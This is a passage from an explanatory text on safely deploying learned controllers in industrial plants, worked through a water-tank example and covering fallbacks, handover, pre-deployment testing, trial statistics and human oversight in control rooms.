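The PLC's start level also has to rise to 3.1 m while a pump is out of service, because switching early isn't enough on its own. If the monitor hands control to the PLC at 3.4 m with the pump off, the old rule keeps the pump off until the level falls to 2.5 m, which uses up the margin gained by switching early. With the higher start level, if the learned controller fails at 3.4 m, the level reaches 3.1 m just as the watchdog expires, the PLC starts the pump, and the tank ends the peak at 1.0 m. On the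 evening with steady consumption of 600 m³/h, keeping the tank at 3.4 m instead of 2.5 m until the cheap tariff begins would cost €13.50.

**Starting states.** For twenty years the old rule almost never had to handle a level much below 2.5 m, because it started the pumps at that level. A learned controller may hand over at 1.6 m with both pumps off. The learned controller is also more likely to fail in unusual conditions, so the fallback has to handle a disproportionate number of difficult cases.

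The worst of these is the stuck level sensor described earlier. If the monitor detects that the reading doesn't match the flow and withdraws the learned controller, control passes to a rule that relies entirely on the same sensor. For this fault the operator needs a different fallback, such as a second level sensor or a person who reads a gauge at the tank and switches the pumps.

When the old controller ran the pumps every day, its faults showed at once. As a fallback it is mostly idle, like a safety function, so its faults stay hidden until it next runs. Suppose it fails once in 20 years on average. If staff test it once a year, it is out of action 2.5% of the time. If they let it run the tank one day a week, that falls to about 0.05%. The chiller-plant researchers switched between controllers daily to get a fair comparison, which also gave them regular evidence that the old rules still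 worked.

Knowledge of the old program fades too. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial sites. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, and 58% would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. An operator who buys a learned controller should therefore keep paying for support of the old one.

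### Heartbeats, handovers and switching back

A learned controller shows that it is still running by sending a heartbeat, usually a number that goes up by one every few seconds. Each new number resets the watchdog timer in the PLC. The number has to change, because a frozen computer can leave its last message in place indefinitely. The program that makes the decisions should send the heartbeat itself, because a heartbeat from a separate program can continue for hours after the model has hung.

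The watchdog should keep the learned controller connected only while it receives the heartbeat signal, so that a cut cable or a dead computer also triggers the fallback. A shorter timer causes more false alarms, while a longer one lets the tank level fall another 3 cm for each extra minute at peak consumption. The heartbeat shows only that the software is running, so the monitor still has to check the plant.

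Some operators may not know whether they need a fallback. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Among AI systems already operating at industrial sites, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, the respondents weren't sure. According to the survey's report, they weren't sure because the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are often separate companies, and none of them documents what the combination can do.

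Equipment can jump when the old controller takes over, because that controller's output may be far from the equipment's current setting. For example, while a learned controller operates a heating valve, the idle PID controller it replaced keeps adding up an error it can't correct. By evening, the PID controller's output may be 90% open while the valve is at 40%, so the valve would swing by 50 percentage points at handover.

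Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller follow the real valve. At every step they reset its accumulated term, I, to

I = u_now − Kp · e − Kd · de/dt

where u_now is the valve's actual position. The controller's output then equals u_now at the moment of handover and moves on smoothly from there.

Pumps that are either on or off can't change over smoothly, but the old rule can also take over in the wrong state. At 3.4 m, it runs the pumps if the tank was last filling and leaves them off if it was last emptying, and after a month on standby its record of which came last may be wrong. It is safer to have the PLC start filling the tank whenever it takes over below, say, 4.0 m.

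Rest times can also delay the fallback. If each pump has to rest for 30 minutes and the learned controller stopped both just before it failed, no water arrives for 40 minutes, including the start-up time. The tank loses 1.2 m in that time, so the monitor would have to switch to the fallback at 2.2 m. Letting the fallback override the rest time lowers the switching level back to 1.6 m.

**Switching back.** If the learned controller loses and regains control at the same tank level, the two controllers can alternate endlessly. Suppose that level is 1.6 m at peak consumption. The fallback starts the pumps, but the level falls to 1.3 m before they begin delivering, and they need 30 minutes to raise it back to 1.6 m. The learned controller then regains control, turns the pumps off and immediately loses control again. The pumps start every 40 minutes, and the tank never gets above 1.6 m.

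The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, like the pendulum's 1 and 0.1. Damare and colleagues return control to the network only when the voltage is likely to stay safe for several more steps. The length of this wait doesn't affect their safety proof, but it did affect the results of retraining the network, which they did while the baseline was in control. The retrained network still failed from some of the five difficult states with the shortest wait, but from none of them with longer waits.

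Returning control to the learned controller at a tank level of 2.5 m would give the fallback at least two hours at peak consumption. But a higher level doesn't mean that anyone has fixed the controller. It could return automatically after a brief loss of the network link, when the cause is known and over. If its commands would have taken the tank below the level limit, staff should have to approve its return, as they did for the rover. A second withdrawal on the same day is a good reason to keep using the old rule until someone finds the cause.

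### Plants that can't stop

The rover could use a stop as its fallback because a stationary rover is harmless, but the pendulum needs control to keep its pole from falling. Most infrastructure is closer to the pendulum. Generation and consumption on a power grid have to match from moment to moment, and switching everything off causes the blackout the operator is trying to prevent. Restarting a large grid can take many hours. A district heating network in January can stop only for a short time.

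The fallback for such a system has to keep running with whatever still works. The microgrid's droop controller can do this because it responds to measurements at its own inverter and doesn't need a forecast or a central computer. If the fallback can't maintain full service, the operator can reduce the service to avoid losing it altogether. A grid operator disconnects some customers to keep the others supplied. With one pump out, the waterworks could ask a large factory to stop drawing water. If that cuts consumption from 900 to 600 m³/h, the water level stops falling.

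An operator can also lose a fallback gradually. Suppose a grid company lets more households connect solar panels because its learned controller can handle the voltage swings. After a few years, the old voltage control may no longer be able to handle them by itself, which would make it hazardous to withdraw the learned controller. The company should check that the old control alone can handle each expansion.

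### Running the plant by hand

If an attacker or a fault also disables the PLCs, the last fallback is manual operation. In one survey, only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours.

The figure comes from Jason Christopher's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), which the SANS Institute presented on 10 November 2026. The survey asked 696 people whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for that long without a central SCADA or distributed control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know, according to Help Net Security. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. Several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

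So the survey doesn't show that 85% of sites would fail. Reports also differ on who answered it. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes them as IT and security professionals. If they were IT and security professionals, many of the 40% may not know what the plant's own staff can do. On the other hand, respondents were judging their own sites, and such judgments can easily be too generous. In a separate, smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue, though only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing.

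Water companies look better prepared, though probably much of the difference is because their survey question set no 48-hour minimum. The SANS Institute found that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems, while the other 39% couldn't or weren't sure. Even 48 hours may not be enough, since almost one in five incidents in a 2025 SANS survey took more than a month to fix completely.

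The question also concerns a much worse event than the withdrawal of a learned controller. If only the learned controller is withdrawn, the PLCs keep running the pumps and nobody has to operate them by hand. A site could therefore be among the 85% and still have an excellent fallback for its machine learning. The 15% figure matters when one attack can disable both the learned controller and the PLCs, for example because the learned controller's network connection also gives access to the PLCs.

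With steady consumption of 600 m³/h under the old rule, the example tank fills and empties between 2.5 and 4.5 m every 3 hours 20 minutes. An operator working by hand would have to start or stop the pumps about 29 times in 48 hours, which a few people working in shifts could manage. A company with 50 such tanks would need about 1,440 operations in the same period, or one every two minutes, at sites scattered across a district.

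Infosecurity Magazine reports that SANS recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the staff who would run the plant by hand. That isn't yet normal practice. According to the executives, 83% of their exercises require IT security staff, but only 58% require plant managers and frontline engineers and operators. The waterworks could start by testing one tank for 48 hours, including both nights, with the PLC ready to take over again if the level drops below 2.0 m.

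## What testing before deployment can show

A 48-hour manual exercise tests pumps, people and procedures that the waterworks already has. A learned controller is new, so the operator needs to both verify and validate it before it runs any pumps. Verification checks that the controller meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the plant.

Suppose the specification for the example tank requires at least one pump to run whenever the level is below 2.25 m. Engineers can verify this by giving the software thousands of levels below 2.25 m and checking that it never answers "no pumps". A controller that passes every time can still let the tank fall to the critical limit of 1.35 m in 90 minutes, because one pump can't keep up with peak consumption. The specification is inadequate even though the software meets it. The same was true of MCAS, which moved the stabiliser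 much as Boeing had specified.

An operator would normally start with tests that can't affect the plant and move gradually towards ones that can.

### Replaying old data

The cheapest test uses readings already stored in the historian. Engineers feed a year of them to the learned controller and compare its outputs with what the old rule did. This quickly finds crude faults, such as software that treats centimetres as metres or crashes when a reading is missing.

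However, the recorded levels stop being valid for the test as soon as the two controllers disagree. If the learned controller leaves the pumps off at 2.5 m where the old rule started them, the next recorded level comes from a tank that was filling. The engineers then have to calculate what the level would have been, which is easy for the tank. If one pump was running and the level fell by 5 cm in 5 minutes, the town used the 50 m³ from the pump and another 25 m³ from the tank, which is 900 m³/h. Consumption hardly depends on the tank level, so the engineers can use the same consumption to recompute the level under the new commands.

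In a more complex plant, a fitted model has to estimate what would have happened. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of cooling data at 10-minute intervals with slightly different supply temperatures and flow rates, and uses a model to estimate the energy each change would have saved. The researchers restricted the search to changes that the model predicted would stay within the temperature and flow limits, so the absence of breaches in the replay is weak evidence of safety.

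Larger changes are harder to assess, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, explain. Routine rules produce data with little variety, while a new controller may take the plant to states that the data doesn't cover. If Q is the true long-run result of action u in state x, and Q̂ is the estimate fitted to the log, the error that matters is

error = average of [Q(x, u) − Q̂(x, u)] over the states and actions the new controller produces

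Engineers can check Q̂ only against the states and actions in the log. The tank's log contains thousands of examples of both pumps starting at 2.5 m, but hardly any examples of the pumps staying off at 1.8 m.

### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can burst a main or jam a sensor as often as they like. They can also vary values they are unsure of, for example each pump's flow rate (540 to 600 m³/h) and start-up time (5 to 15 minutes).

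Bloor and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty, about the values in a model, from uncertainty about whether the model's structure is right. If the tank simulator doesn't include maintenance outages, varying the pump flows won't show what the controller does with one pump missing.

A digital twin is a simulator kept accurate by continual correction with live measurements. Zhang and colleagues used one to test each proposed action before sending it to a real data centre's cooling system, and saved up to 4.09% of the energy without breaking the centre's service commitments. Their theory shows that predicted and real results converge as the twin approaches an exact copy of the plant, but an operator can't use this to tell how close a particular twin is.

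**From simulated results to a decision.** Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a rule for deciding whether a trained controller is ready. They test it under stresses such as sensor noise, delay and drift, and score each run:

score = 1 − (0.5 · violation rate + 0.3 · tail risk + 0.2 · recovery time / run length)

Tail risk here measures how bad the worst cases are. A run with a score below 0.8 counts as a failure, and a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions it is meant to handle, which the operator sets out in a "deployment contract". In the experiments, 70% of these conditions were normal and 30% were stressful.

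A statistical model estimates the failure probability p from about 150 simulated runs, most of them close to the boundary between success and failure. Because this estimate may be too low, Jang and colleagues add a margin q, which they set using 500 other controllers whose simulated results they already know. The rule is then:

- Deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05.
- Don't deploy if p > 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain, and let a conventional controller run the plant.

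They choose q to cover the model's underestimates for at least 90% of the 500 controllers. If a new controller resembles those 500, the chance that it is unsafe and the rule still deploys it is at most 10%.

That guarantee holds only if the new controller is comparable to a random draw from the same population as the 500. It fails if a supplier trains fifty controllers and submits only the best one. The data used to set q must also be separate from the data used to find failures and to train the model, and the model can't change afterwards. The 10% is a share of all the controllers assessed, so if the rule deploys half of them, up to a fifth of those deployed could be unsafe.

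The measured results were better than the guarantee. Of the controllers the rule deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. The rule gave a definite answer for 88.6% of controllers. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%.

All of these tests were simulations, run on a digital twin of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the researchers kept recalibrating the margin. Jang and colleagues say the guarantees hold only relative to the simulator and recommend shadow mode as a further step.

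Abstaining isn't automatically safe either. On the same measure, ordinary PID control had an unsafe share of 22.3%, and cautious predictive control, the type used as the fallback, had 11.2%, although the fallback version also used tighter limits. An operator could use the rule to screen out poor controllers, but should run the old controller through the same simulated tests.

### Proving properties of a neural network

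Engineers test only some of the possible inputs in simulation, however many runs they do. Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range.

Suppose a very small network calculates the following number from the tank level h, and stops both pumps if y is above 2:

y = max(0, h) − max(0, h − 1) + 2 · max(0, h − 3)

The engineers want to prove that it never stops both pumps at any level from 0 to 2.25 m. A verifier puts bounds on each term. The first term is at most 2.25, the second subtracts at least 0, and the third is 0 throughout the range. So y is at most 2.25, which isn't low enough to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range at 1.5 m. Below that, y is at most 1.5. Above it, the second term subtracts at least 0.5, so y is at most 1.75. Both bounds are below 2, which completes the proof.

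Real networks can contain thousands of such terms, and verifiers use tighter bounds and many more splits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how engineers can use one leading tool to certify that a controlled system settles at its target or stays inside a safe region. Researchers also compare such tools every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison, which ran every tool on the same type of hardware, with networks and properties in standard file formats. An operator could require suppliers to deliver their networks in such a format, so that someone else can check them.

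The proof about y covers only one decision, but the town's water supply depends on a long sequence of them. *Vancomycert* (2026), which presents a certified controller for drug delivery, points out that checking a network in isolation can't show that the system it controls stays safe over time.

Checking the network and the plant together is harder because each action changes the next input. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), some tools analyse both together but have limited ways of handling the network. Others analyse them separately, which works for larger networks but leaves two different kinds of result to combine. Exact methods also scale poorly to plants with many variables and to deep networks, so Harapanahalli and Coogan train the controller and its safety certificate together in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). *Engineering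 Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that the tools can express only a limited range of properties.

A practical alternative is to prove that a simple rule keeps the plant safe, and then verify that the network always obeys the rule. *Vancomycert* mentions a method of this kind, demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance. For the tank, the rule could be to run both pumps whenever the level is 1.8 m or lower. In the worst case, the network turns the pumps off when the level is just above 1.8 m. Five minutes later the level is 1.65 m and the network has to start both pumps. The level falls to 1.35 m in the 10 minutes before they deliver water, and then rises.

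A network proven to obey this rule keeps the tank at or above the critical limit if both pumps work, the level sensor is accurate and consumption stays at or below 900 m³/h. Engineers can't confirm any of those conditions by examining the network.

### Real hardware with a simulated plant

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment exchanges signals with a simulation. Car makers test whole powertrains this way, and the powertrain exchanges speed and torque signals with a simulated vehicle. *Experimental Validation of Innovative Control Concepts for Powertrain Test Beds* (2024) notes that the test bed has to follow the simulation promptly for the conditions to be realistic. Delays matter less for the tank, since its level changes by only a few centimetres a minute.

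The waterworks could connect the learned controller and the gateway to a spare PLC that runs the site's own program, while a computer simulates the tank by supplying level readings and responding to pump commands. Engineers can check whether the PLC rejects a start level of 1.9 m when the limit is 2.0 m, and whether it discards a command after 15 minutes. They can also freeze the level reading at 3.0 m while the simulated tank drains, which would be too risky to try on the town's water supply.

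Many of the faults found this way are in the connections, which a pure simulation leaves out. But the simulated pumps and valves still respond as quickly as the engineers assumed, so this test won't reveal if the real valves now take 15 minutes to open instead of 10.

Some operators can build a small physical copy of the plant and test controllers on it without putting servers in use at risk. For *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues set up a room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and ran several controllers for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the learned controllers used less energy but were poor at keeping the air below the temperature limit.

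### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the learned controller runs on live data, and its outputs are logged but not used. This tests the software on late readings, drifting sensors and anything else in the live data. It also tests the consumption forecast thoroughly, because the town uses the same amount of water whichever controller runs the pumps.

In shadow mode, the learned controller's actions never affect the plant, so the test can't show their effects. In the earlier example of an evening with steady consumption of 600 m³/h, the tank level is 4.5 m at 18:00. The old rule never lets the level fall below 2.5 m. That is above the learned controller's lower limit of 1.5 m, so the controller recommends "no pumps" at all 48 decisions before electricity gets cheaper at 22:00. If staff carried out those 48 recommendations in order, the tank would be empty at 21:45.

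The learned controller would not do this. If it were running the pumps, it would start one at 20:30, when the level reached 1.5 m. But the log contains no evidence of that decision, the one the engineers most need to check.

The savings in the log are also too high. The old rule pumped 2,000 m³ before 22:00 and the learned controller recommended pumping none, which suggests a saving of €60. The actual saving would have been €33, because the learned controller would have had to pump 900 m³ at the evening price to hold the level at 1.5 m.

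Running shadow mode for longer doesn't help, since the old rule keeps refilling the tank at 2.5 m. Engineers can partly solve this by running a simulated tank alongside the real one. The simulation uses the town's live consumption, and the learned controller receives the simulated level instead of the real level. Engineers can then see what the controller does at 1.5 m. This works well for the tank because the arithmetic is simple, but the results again depend on the simulator's assumptions about the pumps.

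### Limited live trials

An operator eventually has to let the learned controller act on the plant to find out how the plant responds. Such trials are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

Zhan and colleagues trained a controller for a commercial data centre in China by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records without trying actions on the plant or in a simulator. They had 20 months of records from one server room and 15 months from another. The training rewarded the controller for staying close to actions in the records, which makes it less likely to rely on unreliable guesses about untested actions.

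Before the software went live in the data centre, the team inspected its proposed actions without carrying them out. They then let it control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, later six, and finally all of them. The software set the fan speeds and valve openings every 5 minutes, averaging each output with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

The controller ran for over 2,000 hours during 2024. For each unit of energy the servers used, the cooling units used 14 to 21% less than under conventional control. The researchers recorded no violations of the safety or operating limits, including a maximum of 25 °C in the aisles that supply the servers with cold air.

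This is a strong result from a working site, though the savings cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. In the first room, these units used about 25 kW, compared with about 550 kW for the servers, so the saving was around 5 kW. The researchers also checked the supply of chilled water and found little change. The largest savings, 20 and 21%, come from periods when the software controlled every unit, which lasted 55 hours in one room and 24 in the other. For much of the rest of the trial, conventionally controlled units in the same room could have limited the effect of a bad decision.

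The industrial energy trial mentioned earlier, from *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, took place on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

Two combined heat and power units and a boiler produced the heat. The learned controller could charge or discharge one storage tank, while a second tank acted as a buffer between the heat sources and the factory. Every 3 minutes, the controller chose one of three options for each heat source and for the tank it controlled, which gave 81 possible combinations. The PLC still operated the individual pumps and valves, and the old rules took over if the buffer's temperature went outside its limits, which were 45 to 85 °C during production.

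The researchers had trained the controller in a detailed simulator, calibrated with measurements from the factory. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within 6% of the measured totals for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggested that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
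|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time between stops, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller did better than the rules on every measure except running time (longer is better, because frequent starts wear out the equipment). On the real plant, it did better only on emissions, by just over 1%. Costs, which fell by 18% in simulation, rose by about 4%.

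The real test lasted only three days for each controller, and the two didn't start from the same state. In simulation, both controllers started at identical temperatures. At the factory, the researchers could fix the heat demand and operating mode, but not the starting temperatures of the storage tanks. Heat already stored in the tanks lowers a controller's operating costs, which could easily account for a difference of 0.3 cents.

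The starting state is a less convincing explanation for the supply temperature. If the shortfall is a simple average over time, the learned controller's extra shortfall of 2.4 K over 72 hours would have to average 29 K to fit entirely within the first six hours. That is more than the 25 K gap between the production target of 70 °C and the lower buffer limit of 45 °C, so the problem probably lasted well beyond the start of the test.

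The simulation correctly predicted the learned controller's unusual use of the storage but got the effect on the plant wrong. Shadow mode would not have revealed this effect either, because the old rules would still have controlled the heat supply.

Running the trial for longer and switching controllers more often would both help. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two controllers in an occupied house for a month each, but the weather differs from month to month. Luo and colleagues reduced that problem in the chiller-plant trials by alternating controllers daily. For the tank, alternating weekly would expose both controllers to similar seasonal conditions and leave enough time for the starting level to stop affecting the results.

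### "It ran without incident, so it is safe"

After a clean trial, someone at the waterworks is likely to say this. The 3/N rule used earlier limits how much a clean trial can prove, and it follows from a short calculation. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time T is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A high rate makes a clean trial unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean trial falls to 5%:

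e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

| Running time without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 365 a year |
| 2,000 hours | 13 a year |
| 3 months | 12 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

Three months without a failure are therefore compatible with an average of one failure a month. The old controller was assumed to cause 0.1 demands a year on the emergency switch. To show from operation alone that the learned controller causes no more than that, the waterworks would have to run it for 30 years without a demand. If a single demand occurs in that time, the required period rises to about 47 years.

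The data-centre trial has the same limitation. Its 2,000 hours are consistent with as many as 13 violations a year, and the 79 hours with every unit under learned control are consistent with as many as about 330.

Three months without a failure rules out a controller that fails often, but can't distinguish a good controller from one that will empty the tank within a few years. A controller that failed once a week on average would have about a 2 in a million chance of running for three months without failing.

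Testing on several tanks at once accumulates operating time faster. If 120 tanks run the same controller for three months, they accumulate 30 years of operation. This works only if the tanks are similar and nobody retrains the controller during the test. Operators also learn little about hot summer evenings from a test that runs from January to March, however many tanks it includes.

For a safety function, engineers count demands instead of hours. If each demand has probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. A claim of 1 failure in 100 demands therefore needs about 300 successful demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508 has a table of such requirements in an optional annex, and that the standard describes very high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way. For software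 on which lives depend, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require an infeasible amount of testing, and that models which extrapolate from a falling number of faults don't avoid the problem.

The 3/T bound leaves out everything else the operator knows. Engineers may have proved that the network starts both pumps at 1.8 m, tested the watchdog on a spare PLC and simulated thousands of burst mains. That evidence can justify much more confidence than three months of running, but the operator should then say that the argument for safety rests on those tests and on the fallback.

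Besides counting incidents, the trial can also show how close the tank came to the critical limit. If the lowest level in three months was 2.1 m, the tank kept a comfortable margin, but if it was 1.4 m, the tank came within 5 cm of the limit. The waterworks should also record every time staff stepped in. Engineers watch a new controller closely during a trial, and incidents may have been avoided largely because someone started a pump by hand before the level reached the limit.

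## Human oversight in the control room

When someone starts a pump by hand during a trial because the learned controller has left it off, the tank stays full enough and no failure appears in the trial's record. Many operators plan to rely on the same watchfulness in normal service. However, human oversight takes several forms, and each requires different things from staff.

Under approval, the controller proposes actions, which take effect only if a person accepts them. Under supervision, the controller acts on its own while staff watch and can step in. Under review, staff check the record afterwards and may tighten the controller's limits or withdraw it.

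*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, reports that railway companies are exploring both approval and supervision. In one arrangement, an assistant suggests ways to reschedule trains after a disruption and the dispatcher checks them, or the dispatcher makes the suggestions and the assistant checks them. In another, the software detects delays and reschedules trains by itself, while supervisors adjust settings such as the delay thresholds.

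Oversight works only if staff have enough time, information that doesn't come from the model, the authority to overrule it, and the skill to choose a better action. Reviewing decisions afterward gives staff more time, but it can't prevent the first mistake.

### Approving 288 recommendations a day

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking the example tank's 288 recommendations a day takes 2 hours 24 minutes. A company with 50 such tanks would have to approve a recommendation every 6 seconds.

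Suppose 1 recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous. Staff would then receive one about every 35 days, or ten a year. If they catch nine out of ten, roughly one a year gets through, twice the 0.5 demands a year assumed earlier for the learned controller. To match the old controller's 0.1 a year, they would have to catch 99 out of 100.

People are unlikely to be that good at spotting something so rare. If staff also reject 1 in 100 sound recommendations by mistake, they turn down about 100 sound recommendations for every dangerous one, and the controller turns out to have been right almost every time they refuse. They learn from this to refuse less often. Psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it.

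The operator can require fewer approvals and reserve them for riskier recommendations. For example, the PLC could require approval only when a recommendation would leave both pumps off below 2.5 m. If that happens four times a day and includes all the dangerous cases, about 1 request in 140 is dangerous. Dangerous requests are still rare, but staff have hours between requests instead of minutes. Setpoint authority reduces the approvals to one.

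Approval also reduces the calculated risk less than it seems to. The earlier risk calculation already included staff responding to the low-level alarm, with an assumed failure rate of 1 in 10. The person who responds to the alarm may be the same person who approved "no pumps" half an hour earlier, for reasons that still seem good to them, so an engineer can't treat the approval and the alarm response as two independent layers of protection.

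### "Staff can override it, so it is safe"

Almost every proposal for a learned controller includes the claim that staff can take over manually. Staff at the waterworks can start the pumps themselves, but they may not do so in time.

Mussi and colleagues call the latest moment at which an action can be started and still work the Last Time To Decide. It equals the deadline minus the time the action takes. At peak consumption with the pumps off, the water level in the tank falls from 1.6 m to 1.0 m in 20 minutes. The pumps need 10 minutes to deliver water, so operators have 10 minutes to notice the problem and decide.

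| Level at which the alarm sounds | Time until 1.0 m | Time left to notice and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2.0 m | 33 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 1.6 m | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1.4 m | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |

Ten minutes is enough time to press a button, but it may not be enough for staff to work out what is going on first. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act sooner has very little information to work from. To give staff 15 to 30 minutes at peak consumption, the alarm would have to sound at between 1.75 and 2.2 m.

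**Independent information.** If the level sensor reads 0.6 m too high, the true level is 1.0 m when the screen shows 1.6 m. The emergency switch is already acting, so staff don't have the 10 minutes the reading implies. The controller, the staff and any forecast on the screen all use the same wrong reading. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would help staff detect the error, since 0.6 m of water changes the pressure by about 0.8 psi.

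**Authority.** A manual command should hold until a person releases it. If staff start both pumps and the learned controller turns them off at its next decision, up to 5 minutes later, the pumps stop before they have delivered any water. MCAS undid the Lion Air pilots' corrections in much the same way.

Staff also need to know that nobody will blame them for using it. Filling the tank early on the evening described above loses up to €33 in savings. If a manager questions every lost saving but never an accepted recommendation, staff will soon stop refusing recommendations.

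Bainbridge argues that automation erodes the operator skills it relies on in an emergency. Experienced operators change a process with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. A skilled operator who has only watched the screens for years may have become inexperienced again. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong.

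This matters less for the tank than for a chemical reactor, because starting a pump takes little skill and the PLC took over that job long ago. But staff can lose their sense of what is normal. Under the old rule, a level of 2.1 m and falling meant that something had broken, whereas it may be routine under a learned controller that waits for cheap electricity.

Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and she asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working.

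### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody there noticed for well over an hour. It was conventional software, without machine learning, and had a rare timing error. The screens gave no sign of the fault because they showed no new alarms, just as they would on a quiet afternoon.

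Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned about disturbances on their own equipment, but the FirstEnergy staff had no matching alarms and doubted the reports. The company's computer staff restarted a server they knew had failed, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were back. Shortly before 16:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread far beyond Ohio. About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power.

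The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that the staff could probably have prevented the wider collapse by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of consumption around Cleveland and Akron in time. They had the authority to do it, and an hour from the loss of the first line. They didn't know they needed to. (The task force also blamed untrimmed trees, poor understanding of the system's weaknesses, and inadequate support from the regional coordinator.)

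The failure would look much the same at the waterworks. If the display freezes at 3.0 m during peak consumption with the pumps off, the true level takes 57 minutes to fall to 1.3 m, the last point at which a person can usefully start the pumps. An adviser that reads the frozen value will keep recommending "no pumps", and its advice will look sensible.

### What experiments have measured

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, the best-known statistical support for Bainbridge's concern. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree is higher if automation does more of the work at a given stage, or if it extends to later stages, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that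 a higher degree of automation makes its failures more harmful, just as a taller tree falls harder.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The average was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. More automation therefore tended to go with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed.

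The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions. The averages in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90, though not all six measured both. This is a reason for the waterworks to choose forecasts over recommendations if staff may have to take over. But the method used only the order of the results, so it can't show how much worse people would perform. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

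Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and the expected drop in performance after a failure didn't appear.

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in that study was a valve that didn't close. The automated support never broke down or gave wrong advice. They add that there were only eight crews in each condition, that the study didn't measure routine performance, and that it tested whether crews knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues are defending their own result, but their first objection is good, because waterworks operators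 worry about a learned controller that is itself wrong. Even Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real control rooms.

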